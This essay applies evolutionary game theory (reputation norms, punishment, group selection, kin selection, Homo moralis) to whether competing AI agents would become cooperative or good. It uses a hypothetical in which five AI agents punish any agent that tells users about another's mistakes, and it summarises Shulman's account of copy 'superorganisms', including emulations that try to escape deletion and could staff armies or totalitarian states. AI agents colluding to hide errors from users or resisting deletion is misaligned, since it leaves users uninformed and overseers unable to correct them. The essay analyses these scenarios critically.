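A better rule would treat refusing to help a cheat differently from cheating. In papers from 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for such rules. In their model, every agent carries a public label, "good" or "bad", and a social norm has two parts. The action rule determines whether an agent helps, given its own label and the recipient's. The assessment rule determines the agent's new label, given both old labels and what it did. With two labels and two actions, there are 16 action rules and 256 assessment rules, or 4,096 norms. According to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, only eight of these sustained cooperation against both unconditional defectors and rare mutants with any other action rule.

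Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list four principles that the leading eight share:

- Good agents help good agents and remain good.
- An agent that refuses to help a good agent becomes bad.
- A good agent can refuse to help a bad agent and remain good.
- A bad agent becomes good again by helping a good agent.

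The eight norms differ on how to judge a good agent that helps a bad one, and on how two bad agents should treat each other.

*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes one of the eight, stern judging, which has an especially simple assessment rule. An agent is labelled "good" if it helps a good agent or refuses to help a bad one, and "bad" otherwise. The action rule is to help good agents and refuse bad ones. The following table traces the norm through four encounters among Ann, Bob, Cara and Dan, who all start as good.

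| Encounter | What happens | New label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob refuses to help Ann, who is good | Bob becomes bad |
| 2 | Cara refuses to help Bob, who is bad | Cara stays good |
| 3 | Dan helps Cara, who is good | Dan stays good |
| 4 | Bob helps Dan, who is good | Bob becomes good again |

Bob receives nothing and gives up 1 in the fourth encounter, so he ends with −1. If he had helped Ann in the first, he would have given up another 1, but Cara would have helped him in the second, and the benefit of 3 would have left him with 1. Under image scoring, Cara would have become bad for refusing Bob, and Dan would then have refused Cara and become bad himself.

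Stern judging can remain stable despite many mistakes, as long as everyone sees the same labels. Glynatsi and her co-authors considered three kinds of error: assigning the wrong label, failing to carry out intended help, and mistaking a refusal for help. If each occurs 10 per cent of the time, the norm is stable when b is more than about 1.54 times c. But a population in which everyone always refuses to help is also stable, so a good norm does not guarantee that cooperation will start.

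### When agents disagree about who is good

The leading eight assume that everyone agrees on everyone else's label. Hilbe and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). In their model, agents form their own opinions from what they happen to see, which they sometimes misinterpret. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), they found that under some of these conditions the leading eight are no longer stable once agents' observations diverge.

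A single error can lead to more disagreements about who is good. Suppose Cara wrongly believes that Bob cheated Ann, while Dan knows that he did not. Cara refuses to help Bob and considers this justified. Dan sees her refuse a good agent and decides that she is bad. When Dan later refuses to help Cara, anyone who shares her view of Bob may decide that Dan is bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) describes how such disagreements can split a population into groups that regard each other as bad, even though everyone follows the same norm.

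Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, found that the stability of cooperation depends on how closely opinions are correlated. They proved that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if opinions are statistically independent. In that case, an agent can't infer an onlooker's opinion of Bob from its own, so it can't predict whether the onlooker will see a refusal to help Bob as justice or as cheating. The agent does best to help either everyone or nobody, depending on the value of a good reputation.

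Agents that see the same events can still disagree too often for a norm to be stable. Murase and Hilbe simulated a population in which every agent watched every interaction but made its own judgement, with a 2 per cent chance of error. Under stern judging, when one agent considered a third agent good, there was only a 50 per cent chance that another agreed. Stern judging was unstable however large the benefit of helping.

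Simple standing, a more lenient member of the leading eight, kept agreement at about 98 per cent in the same setting, but it is stable only if b is less than about twice c. Most bad labels here stem directly or indirectly from one observer's mistake, so when an agent thinks Bob is bad, a random onlooker has only about an even chance of agreeing. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that refuses Bob therefore loses about 1.5 on average and saves only 1. Agents do better to help him anyway, which removes the penalty for cheating.

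Gossip can bring opinions closer together. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) models agents that exchange opinions between rounds. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 2 per cent error rate, Murase and Hilbe's formulas imply that stern judging becomes stable once an agent's good opinion of someone has about a 67 per cent chance of matching another agent's opinion. At that point, agents still help in only about 60 per cent of encounters. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents also use gossip to build reputations.

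More careful judgement can help even without communication. Schmid and colleagues replaced the two labels with scores from −5 to 5, so that one misjudged action rarely changed how an agent treated its partner. In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and a 5 per cent error rate, three of the leading eight produced cooperation in almost 90 per cent of interactions, but stern judging still failed. Michel-Mata and colleagues had agents look at two of a partner's past actions and consider the partner good if at least one was good. With b five times c and error rates of 2 per cent, agents cooperated in more than 99.8 per cent of interactions, even under stern judging.

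These two results for stern judging are compatible. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that their strategy could persist once it was common, but could not spread among defectors when it was rare. Schmid and colleagues also used simulations to test whether a norm could establish itself in a population of defectors, and stern judging rarely did.

### A common record for AI agents

AI agents could in principle share a complete, tamper-proof record of their dealings, which would restore both conditions that reputation depends on. The chance q of knowing a partner's record would rise to nearly 1, however large the population. Agents would also agree about one another, provided they all applied the same norm to the same history. Stern judging could then be stable again at almost any b greater than c.

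A record protected against tampering can still contain entries that were false when agents made them. Glynatsi and her co-authors note that defectors have an incentive to misrepresent what they did. If some refusals are recorded as help, defectors are penalized less. For example, if half of all refusals were recorded as help and there were no other errors, stern judging would require b to be more than twice c.

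A record also has to stay attached to the agent that earned it. People cannot easily abandon their identity, but an AI agent's operator might register it under a new name every time it refuses to help. Since Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators help strangers, such an agent would receive help indefinitely. Distrusting every newcomer would prevent this but also exclude honest ones. An AI agent can also change greatly while keeping its name, so a good record might describe a version that its operator has since replaced.

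Whoever keeps the record gains considerable power. Schmid and colleagues point out that shared reputations arise naturally when a central authority makes all the assessments. Such an authority could prevent disagreements, but its mistakes and biases would affect every agent's judgement. If it marked an honest agent as bad, the other agents would refuse to help that agent and keep their own good labels by doing so.

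### What the label "good" means

Indirect reciprocity resembles human morality more closely than tit-for-tat does, because it includes praise, blame, justified punishment and a way to make amends. The biologist Richard Alexander argued that indirect reciprocity is the basis of moral systems, and Nowak and Sigmund found his argument convincing. Someone who thinks competition will make AIs good could reasonably cite this resemblance.

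But "good" in these models means only that an agent qualifies for help. Glynatsi and her co-authors treat the two labels as interchangeable, because swapping "good" and "bad" throughout a norm leaves everyone's behaviour and payoffs unchanged. Under stern judging, an agent that helps a bad agent becomes bad, even when many people would call the help kind or merciful because the recipient needed it desperately or had committed only a slight offence.

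The labels could also reward behaviour that has nothing to do with helping. Under stern judging and similar norms, a good label is worth about as much as one extra benefit b. An agent will therefore perform any act that reliably earns it a good label instead of a bad one, as long as the act reduces its payoff by less than b. With b = 3, agents would give up as much as 3 units of payoff to keep their good label, even if the act was useless or harmed someone else.

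### Punishment can enforce any rule

Direct punishment makes this problem more general. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, studied groups in which members can punish those who break a rule, at some loss to themselves. Punishers benefit the whole group, so members who cooperate without punishing can exploit them (Henrich and Boyd 2001). Boyd and Richerson showed that strategies that also punish anyone who fails to punish can make cooperation evolutionarily stable if the penalties are large enough. The same strategies can stabilise any other behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether or not it benefits the group.

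Suppose five AI agents follow a rule against telling users about one another's mistakes. An agent that reported a mistake would gain 1 from a grateful user, but the other four would each pay 0.2 to fine it 1, leaving it 3 worse off overall. An agent that refused to join in the punishment would save 0.2, but the three remaining enforcers would fine it a total of 3. So no agent gains by breaking the rule or by declining to enforce it. While all five obey, no one is fined, and the rule costs almost nothing to maintain. Yet all five would earn more without it, and their users would be better informed.

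The folk theorem had already shown that repeated games can support many different outcomes. Boyd and Richerson's result is more troubling for the argument that competition produces morality, because the enforcers in their model behave much like moral people. They obey the rule at a cost to themselves, punish violators and condemn those who ignore violations. Someone who saw AI agents behave this way would still need to know what the rule required before concluding that the behaviour was good.

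The result shows that harmful rules can last, but does not show that they are likely to arise. Groups with better rules might outcompete a group with a harmful one. But competition within the group would not remove the rule, because nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

### Cooperation and welfare

Even a rule that requires cooperation can leave agents worse off if it costs too much to enforce. Han, Duong and Perc (2024) measured both cooperation and welfare in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, with welfare defined as the population's total payoff after all the costs of encouraging cooperation. They simulated 50 players in a game equivalent to a one-meeting donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Players imitated those with higher payoffs and occasionally changed strategy at random.

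In one set of simulations, players could always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate and then give up 1 unit of payoff to punish a defecting partner. In another set, the third option was to cooperate and then give up 1 unit to reward a cooperating partner. Across simulations, the amount each punishment took from its target, or each reward gave, ranged from 0 to 5. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, especially when it was powerful and selection was weak. But reward produced higher welfare in most cases, and welfare usually fell as punishment became more powerful.

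The payoffs help to explain this. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 2, so their combined payoff is 1. If the cooperator then gives up 1 to take 3 from the defector, the combined payoff falls to −3. Punishment makes up for this loss only if it prevents enough defection later. Giving up 1 to reward a partner with 3, however, raises the combined payoff by 2. The finding that reward is better for welfare therefore depends partly on the assumption that the recipient gains more from a reward than the giver loses.

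Han and colleagues also simulated an outside institution that rewarded cooperators or fined defectors. Rewards and fines of equal strength and efficiency produced the same level of cooperation, but rewards led to positive welfare under a much wider range of conditions. Fines led to positive welfare only if each unit the institution spent took more than two units from defectors.

Welfare sometimes peaked below the highest level of cooperation. It peaked at about 80 per cent cooperation when each unit spent on fines took 3 from defectors, and at about 50 per cent when each unit spent on rewards gave cooperators only 0.7. Stronger incentives could push cooperation close to 100 per cent, but the extra cooperation was worth less than it cost. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), a related paper, reports that stable populations with similar levels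 of cooperation can differ substantially in welfare.

A marketplace that fined AI agents heavily for every breach of contract could therefore achieve nearly perfect compliance and still leave the agents and the operator worse off overall than a more lenient one. Reputation systems also have costs, which Han and colleagues did not model, though they noted that making reputations public may require spending on institutions or communication. With b = 3 and c = 1, each agent gains 2 from giving and receiving help once. If keeping the shared record cost more than that, the agents would be better off without the record, even if they then refused to help one another.

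## Group selection: cooperation within groups that compete with each other

Competition between groups might remove the harmful rules that Boyd and Richerson described. In this process, which biologists call group selection, some groups outgrow or replace others, and the traits common in the successful groups spread. Darwin thought that tribes with many brave, sympathetic and faithful members would defeat other tribes. Millidge's account of human kindness relies on the same idea.

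### How a trait can lose in every group and still spread

Suppose two groups of 100 agents play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and agents meet only members of their own group. Group A starts with 80 helpers and group B with 20. Each agent leaves a number of copies of itself equal to 2 plus its average payoff. For simplicity, assume an agent's chance of meeting a helper equals the share of helpers in its group.

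| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Copies per helper | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.04 |
| Copies per non-helper | 4.4 | 2.6 | 2.96 |
| Helpers afterwards | 272 of 360 (75.6%) | 32 of 240 (13.3%) | 304 of 600 (50.7%) |

Helpers lose ground in both groups, yet their share of the whole population rises, because group A grows faster and most helpers live there.

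An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects. Let p be the share of helpers in the whole population, pⱼ the share in group j, and w̄ the average number of copies per agent. Then

w̄Δp = (b − c) × (variance of pⱼ between groups) − c × (average variance within groups)

The first term is the advantage of groups with more helpers, and the second is the disadvantage of helpers inside each group. Here the variance is 0.09 between groups and 0.16 within them, so the right-hand side is 2 × 0.09 − 1 × 0.16 = 0.02. Dividing by w̄ = 3 gives a rise of 0.0067, or two thirds of a percentage point, as in the table.

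Let F be the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Rearranging the equation shows that helping spreads if F > c/b. This condition has the same form as those for direct reciprocity and reputation, and F takes the place of relatedness in the condition for kin. In the example, F is 0.36, just above the c/b of one third. If both groups had started with 50 helpers, F would have been zero, and the helpers' share would have fallen to about 42 per cent in one step.

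The helpers' gain in the example is also temporary. Group A soon makes up nearly the whole population, and helpers then decline inside it with nothing to offset their losses. Group selection can sustain cooperation only if some process keeps creating differences between groups.

### How many groups, and how large

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak modelled such a process in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006). Agents play the donation game within their group, and those with higher payoffs reproduce faster. A group that reaches its maximum size n sometimes splits at random into two, and one of the other groups then disappears, so the number of groups stays at m. Groups of cooperators grow faster and therefore split more often. When selection is weak and splits are rare, selection favours cooperation if

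b/c > 1 + n/m

"Favours" means that a single cooperator's descendants are more likely to take over the population than they would be if strategy did not affect success.

With b/c = 3 and ten groups of ten (n = 10, m = 10), the threshold is 2, so selection favours cooperation. With only four groups of the same size, the threshold rises to 3.5 and selection opposes cooperation. These figures are rough because the formula is an approximation that works best for many groups. Large groups hinder cooperation because a cooperator's descendants must first take over their own group, where defectors do better. More groups help because they give competition between groups more influence.

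Biologists dispute whether this process is distinct from kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it benefits relatives who share it. Traulsen and Nowak thought it was, but in 2007 Laurent Lehmann and colleagues derived the same results from kin selection theory. For models like this one, both theories predict that helping spreads if the agents that receive help are sufficiently more likely than average to be helpers themselves.

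### Parochial altruism and war

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, groups compete only by growing, but human groups have also competed by fighting. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 people with two inherited traits. Each person is either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant, which makes four types. Altruists give up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which their whole group shares equally. Parochial people are hostile to other groups, while tolerant people trade with them.

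| Type | Contributes to the group | Trades with other groups | Fights for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Each generation, every group meets another. The more parochial members the two groups have, the more likely the meeting will be hostile. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. War kills 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides. A defeated group also loses a fraction of its surviving members equal to two and a half times that difference, and the winners' offspring take the vacant places. For example, if half of one group and a fifth of the other are parochial altruists, a hostile meeting has a 30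 per cent chance of leading to war, and defeat kills three quarters of the losers who survived the fighting.

Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. An altruist gets back less than a tenth of what it contributes, so non-altruists in the same group do better. Tolerant altruists don't fight, so they win no territory to make up for this. Parochial non-altruists give up trade worth as much as 0.026 per generation, and they don't fight either. But when the same people have both traits, their groups win wars and spread. Even then, a parochial altruist would usually leave more offspring if it switched to another type. The combination survives because the people who benefit when parochial altruists win wars are mostly parochial altruists too.

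The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful state, only 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists, 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile, and most people were tolerant non-altruists. The population could move from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Larger groups and more migration reduced both parochial altruism and deaths in war.

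Altruism in the warlike state achieved little. In a population of parochial altruists, each person would gain 0.01 per generation, before counting deaths in war. In a population of tolerant non-altruists, each would gain 0.026 from trade alone. A population of tolerant altruists would do best, at 0.036 each, but selection rarely produced that combination. In this model, competition between groups produces people who make sacrifices for one another, but it also makes them hostile to outsiders and leaves them worse off than tolerant non-altruists.

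### The evidence from hunter-gatherers

Whether human altruism actually evolved this way depends partly on how often early groups fought. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, collected estimates from 15 archaeological studies and eight studies of more recent hunter-gatherers. On average, war caused about 14 per cent of deaths. He then used a version of the Price equation to calculate the largest cost an altruistic trait could impose on its bearer and still spread:

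c* = 2kλ[F/(1 − F) + 1/n]

Here k is the chance per generation that a group fights a decisive war, and λ measures how much having more altruists improves the group's chance of winning.

Among the Anbara of northern Australia, war caused about 4.5 per cent of deaths, which Bowles converted to k = 0.09. Only about 4 per cent of the genetic variation in the region lay between groups, so F = 0.04. With n = 26 and λ = 2, c* is 0.029, or about 3 per cent of an average person's reproductive success. Without competition between groups, a trait that reduced reproductive success by 3 per cent would fall from 90 per cent of a group to 10 per cent in 150 generations. For the Murngin, a neighbouring people with more deaths in war, c* was 0.133. War can make up for small genetic differences between groups because winning has such a large effect.

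The result depends on λ, which Bowles said nobody can measure for hunter-gatherers. He also acknowledged that burial sites may be unrepresentative and that archaeologists cannot always tell a death in war from a murder within the group. He concluded only that war could have favoured costly altruism.

The peace and conflict researchers Fry and Söderberg challenged the view that war was frequent in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013). They examined all 148 killings in the main early accounts of 21 nomadic forager societies. Where the record was clear, 55 per cent involved one killer and one victim, and most had personal motives such as jealousy or revenge. Ten societies had no killings by more than one person. One Australian people, the Tiwi, accounted for 69 of the 148 killings.

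Bowles replied in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013) that his model requires the share of all deaths caused by war, whereas Fry and Söderberg had measured the share of killings that count as war. A society can have many murders and still lose enough people in war to affect its evolution. The Tiwi, whom his critics considered exceptionally violent, had a below-average rate of war deaths in his data. He also argued that their sample understated ancient warfare because it excluded settled foragers and covered societies already under state authority.

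Glowacki (2024) reviewed the debate in *The controversial origins of war and peace* and concluded that small-scale war and cooperation between groups are both older than farming. According to *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025), most scholars now find the genetic version of Choi and Bowles's model implausible. A cultural version, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations, remains open.

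Böhm and his co-authors tested the cultural version by asking people to divide money between themselves and others. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, people who lived near hostile neighbours were more generous to their own group than those farther away, but not more biased against the neighbours. Among Americans, bias was stronger between groups that participants saw as more in conflict, while generosity was about the same. In the American and German samples, more generous people also tended to be less biased against other groups. Altruism and hostility therefore don't always go together, even if war sometimes favours the combination.

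### Competing groups of AI agents

For AI agents, the competing groups might be the fleets of agents that different companies run, the military and administrative systems of rival states, or families of agents built on the same underlying model. In each case, agents that share information and help one another could make their group more successful. Hendrycks expects such AI groups to exclude people.

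Cooperation looks unlikely to evolve if the agents in a fleet reproduce independently. With five companies that each run up to 1,000 agents, Traulsen and Nowak's formula requires helping to benefit the recipient about 200 times as much as it harms the helper. But a company can choose which of its agents to copy, and this choice could matter more than the number of groups. In the two-group example, the most successful individuals are the non-helpers in group A, who leave 4.4 copies each. A company that copied the best individual performer would therefore spread free riding. If it copied the whole of group A instead, about three quarters of the agents in the resulting fleet would help.

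Whether cooperation wins can depend on whether agents compete only within their own group or also with members of other groups. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models. Groups of six agents contributed to a shared fund, and if the fund fell short of its target, a simulated disaster could destroy everyone's savings. Within any one group, agents that contributed less did better, whether or not the group succeeded. The paper then used the measured payoffs to simulate agents that imitate higher earners. When one group was the whole population, imitation favoured the model that contributed least, and groups succeeded less often. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share won when the risk of disaster was moderate or high. No group replaced another in this simulation, but low contributors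 had to compete with agents from groups that had met their targets.

Huynh and colleagues also mention an experiment in which language models' prompts evolved. The prompts came to favour defection when selection acted on individuals, but remained prosocial when it acted on groups.

Rivalry may also change how agents behave without any selection. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, put language-model agents into two teams of three that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With two of the three models tested, agents cooperated most when they played both teammates and rivals and their team was competing for the higher score. However, agents without teams had the goal of maximising their personal score, while agents who played both teammates and rivals were also told to maximise their team's score. Some of the extra cooperation may therefore have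 come from following instructions.

Copying could make group selection much faster among AI agents than among people. A tribe that wins a war needs a generation to fill the losers' territory, but a company could switch all its agents to a successful rival's design in a day. Nobody has to destroy the losing group. *Emergence of kinship structures and descent systems*, which models societies that replace slower-growing ones, notes that the replacement can represent either invasion or imitation. Copying an entire design also preserves the differences between groups, at least until every company has adopted the same one.

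Movement of individual agents between groups has the opposite effect because it makes the groups more alike. If five randomly chosen agents from each group in the earlier example swapped places before playing, group A would have about 77 helpers and group B about 23. F would fall from 0.36 to 0.29, below the required third, and helping would decline overall. Traulsen and Nowak found that migration raises their threshold to 1 + z + n/m, where z is the average number of migrants a group sends out during its lifetime. With ten groups of ten and b/c = 3, helping would be favored only if each group sent out, on average, fewer than one migrant in its lifetime. Companies that hire agents from a common marketplace, or imitate one another's best individual agents, would probably exceed that limit easily.

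### Trade can reward tolerance

Movement and contact between groups can also make cooperation less parochial. *The evolution of universal cooperation* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2023) models two groups of four agents. Each agent can give up 1 unit to produce a benefit of 2 units for its own group or 3 units for both groups, or it can contribute nothing. Agents then meet in pairs and can reward each other for their contributions. Parochial cooperators reward parochial members of their own group, while universal cooperators reward universal cooperators from either group.

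When agents met only members of their own group, parochial cooperation won. When they were equally likely to meet members of either group, universal cooperation could win if the rewards were large enough. With smaller rewards, opening the groups' boundaries led to free riding, while closed groups still sustained parochial cooperation.

In an experiment with people, the estimated probability of contributing to both groups rose from 52 per cent with closed group boundaries to 73 per cent with open ones. The probability of contributing only to one's own group fell from 37 to 20 per cent. Participants who met people from both groups also gave more help to universal cooperators than to parochial ones.

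AI agents that trade widely might therefore learn or evolve to treat other groups well. But in further simulations, Gross and colleagues found that dividing a population into many small groups favours parochial cooperation, and Traulsen and Nowak found that such a division makes it easier for cooperation to evolve at all. So the conditions that best protect cooperation from free riders may also confine it to the group.

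The tolerance in this model also depends on rewards. Universal cooperators do well because members of the other group can help them in return. Under this model, AI agents therefore have no reason to protect outsiders who can't help them, who might include humans whose work and business the agents no longer need.

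## Copies: cooperation among agents that share the same code

In the earlier example, both groups contained helpers and free riders. A company can instead fill a whole group with copies of one helpful program, so that helpers deal only with helpers and no free rider can exploit them. Identical twins and the cells of a body come close to this in nature, and the theory biologists use to explain cooperation among relatives applies to AI copies with little change.

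### Hamilton's rule

W. D. Hamilton, who later worked with Axelrod, published that theory in 1964. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) explains that an animal that saves a close relative may also save copies of the genes that led it to help, and the relative's offspring can then spread those genes. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines relatedness, r, as the probability that a gene in the helper is also in the recipient because both inherited it from the same ancestor.

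The donation game shows how r affects selection. Suppose that with probability r an agent's partner has inherited the same strategy, and that otherwise the partner comes at random from a population in which a share x are helpers. The average payoffs are:

- helper: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c
- non-helper: b(1 − r)x

The helper's payoff is higher by rb − c, so helping spreads if

rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule. With b = 3 and c = 1, relatedness must exceed one third.

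| Partner | r | Helper's advantage (3r − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cousin | 1/8 | −0.625 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | −0.25 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Exact copy | 1 | 2 |

When r = 1, the rule becomes b > c, so selection favours any help that gives the recipient more offspring than the helper loses, even if the helper dies. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane said that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, a remark that *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* repeats. A program that died to save one copy of itself would break even. Suppose two copies would each leave four new copies. If one deletes itself and the freed memory lets the other leave nine, there are nine new copies instead of eight.

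Biologists disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. Some hold that it almost never applies, and others that it is as general as natural selection (Matthijs van Veelen, *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, 2025). The donation game avoids most of this dispute because b and c are the same whatever the partner does.

In the rule's most general form, relatedness (r) can be positive between individuals who are not kin. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that this can happen through "greenbeard" mechanisms, which bring together carriers of the same trait. The rule also applies to things without minds. *Kin Selection in the RNA World* applies it to molecules that may have existed before cells did, and finds that they evolve cooperation more readily if they mostly interact with identical molecules.

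### The same code with conflicting goals

Copies that share all their code have r = 1, but they can still have different goals. For example, a trading program's goal might be to increase the balance of whichever account it controls. If two copies with separate accounts play the donation game once, each does better by refusing to donate. If the program's goal were instead to increase its company's total balance, the copies would share a goal and would donate, because each donation would cost the company 1 and bring it 3.

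Hamilton's rule predicts which of the two programs will spread. If each program's copies deal only with one another and the more profitable program gets copied more, the second program will replace the first, because its copies earn 2 each while the first program's copies earn nothing. This takes time and requires both programs to exist, so the rule doesn't guarantee that a new fleet of identical agents will cooperate from the start.

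### Shulman's superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives the fullest account of how selection might act on copies. It concerns whole brain emulations, hypothetical computer models detailed enough to behave like particular human brains. Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He called these groups superorganisms. He extended the argument to intelligent programs in general in a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

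A superorganism gets most of its advantage from having members that accept deletion. People work much better at some times than at others, so an operator could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might increase productivity several-fold. An operator could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape.

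Shulman expected this advantage to lead to dominance in a competitive market. If emulations are cheap to copy, their owners will keep making copies until an emulation's wages barely cover the rent on its hardware. A lineage that is even modestly more productive can then outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that refuse deletion can no longer afford to run. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them.

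Some emulations might accept deletion even if they don't love the group, because they see being deleted and replaced with a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But that view is about a person's successor, and an emulation might care about its successors without caring about other copies of the same original. Shulman replied that such an emulation would still want its successors to get along. If A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both, A has a reason to make B and C care equally about each other.

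The unity that makes copies generous to one another also removes a reason for them not to attack others. Shulman gives the example of a country that can destroy its enemy with a surprise attack, but only if it accepts retaliation that will kill 90 per cent of its own population. This would be a disaster for people who value their own lives, but for a superorganism that can soon replace its lost members, it would resemble the deletions of an ordinary day.

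Copies with matching values could also staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force. Shulman thought they might enforce a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state. He thought rival superorganisms could cooperate too, by forming joint inspection teams to enforce treaties. However, cooperation between lineages would rest on monitoring and punishment.

### Hanson's copy clans

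The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that Shulman had underestimated how much a superorganism gives up by keeping its members' values the same. Copies that do different jobs change in different ways, and merging what they have learned into a single mind may be impossible. A superorganism that keeps restarting one version must therefore use an emulation that is good on average, while its competitors use the best emulation for each task. Hanson also doubted that an operator could separate a mind's values from the rest of it and copy them unchanged into every member.

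Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could bring most of the same gains. An emulation could agree, before its operator copied it, that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by copies of other people, and extending those rights to dealings among copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

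In the society Hanson envisages, all the emulations copied from one person form a clan. Clans are legally liable for their members' actions, so they regulate members' behaviour to protect a shared reputation. Most emulations are content to make a copy of themselves for a few hours' work and then end the copy, which they see as a choice about what to remember. Too much loyalty within a clan would put copies in jobs that don't suit them, so Hanson expects firms and cities to guard against clans that favour their own members, much as industrial societies weakened the power of extended families.

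Hanson and Shulman agree that copies would cooperate more easily than strangers, but they disagree about how large a cooperating group could become. History supports Hanson, since teams and firms share values more fully than nations do. His objection about learning is weaker for AI agents that do short, similar jobs, because they can start each job from the same saved version and have little to learn while doing it. In Hanson's account, clan members deal honestly with outsiders because courts and customers can punish the clan, so the reputation mechanism applies to the clan instead of the individual.

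### Homo moralis

Hamilton's rule describes agents' behaviour but not their preferences. In *Homo Moralis*, the economists Alger and Weibull (2013) asked which preferences selection would favour. In their model, agents from a large population meet in pairs. Each agent does whatever best satisfies its own preferences and can't see its partner's. Selection then copies agents according to the payoffs they actually receive.

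Alger and Weibull proved that selection favours agents that maximise

(1 − k) × (own payoff) + k × (own payoff if the partner acted the same way)

A *Homo moralis* agent has a degree of morality, k. An agent with k = 0 is purely selfish, while one with k = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did it. Selection favours the value of k that equals the assortment in the population, which here means the chance that a member of a very rare type meets another member of that type.

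A rare newcomer meets its own type with probability k, in which case its partner acts as it does. Otherwise it meets an established agent. Its average payoff is therefore the sum that the established agents already maximise. If they have found the best action by that measure, a newcomer that acts differently must do worse.

In the donation game, helping changes an agent's own payoff by −c, whatever its partner does. If the partner acted the same way, helping instead of refusing would change its payoff by b − c. *Homo moralis* therefore helps if

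(1 − k)(−c) + k(b − c) > 0

which simplifies to k > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent with k = 0.5 values helping at 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so it helps. With k = 0.25, the value is −0.25 and it refuses. Since k equals assortment, this is Hamilton's rule again. Agents that only ever meet copies of themselves would have k = 1 and help whenever b exceeds c.

The third step of the argument from competition to goodness is that agents will hold cooperation as a value. This result supports that step better than the models of reciprocity do. *Homo moralis* helps even when it will never meet its partner again and nobody is watching. Its degree of morality, k, also does not depend on the payoffs of a particular game. Fines and rewards would change its behavior, but selection would not change k as long as the pattern of meetings stayed the same.

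But the theorem protects these agents only against types that behave differently. In the donation game, an altruist that counts its partner's payoff at a fraction k of its own also helps when k exceeds c/b, as does an agent that helps out of habit whenever assortment is high enough. When all these agents help, selection in that game does not favor one type over another. Alger and Weibull's claim that other preferences fail also depends on technical conditions. They had to strengthen the conditions for a similar claim in a 2016 paper, as they explain in *Evolution and Kantian morality*, but the result on the stability of *Homo moralis* stood.

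### Kant's rule and the agent's own type

Alger and Weibull compare the second part of the formula to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. Kant meant his principle to hold for all rational beings, but the weight k depends on how often an agent meets its own type, so the same agent could be generous at home and selfish in an anonymous market.

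Alger and Weibull illustrate this with business students who form partnerships after graduation. Each class has 100 students, a new way of teaching ethics influences 40 of them on average, and half of all partnerships are between classmates. Assortment is then 39/99 × 0.5, or about 0.2. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, students with k = 0.2 would not help anyone. If students can recognise their classmates, the degree of morality in their model is about 0.39 between classmates and zero between students from different classes, so students would help only their classmates.

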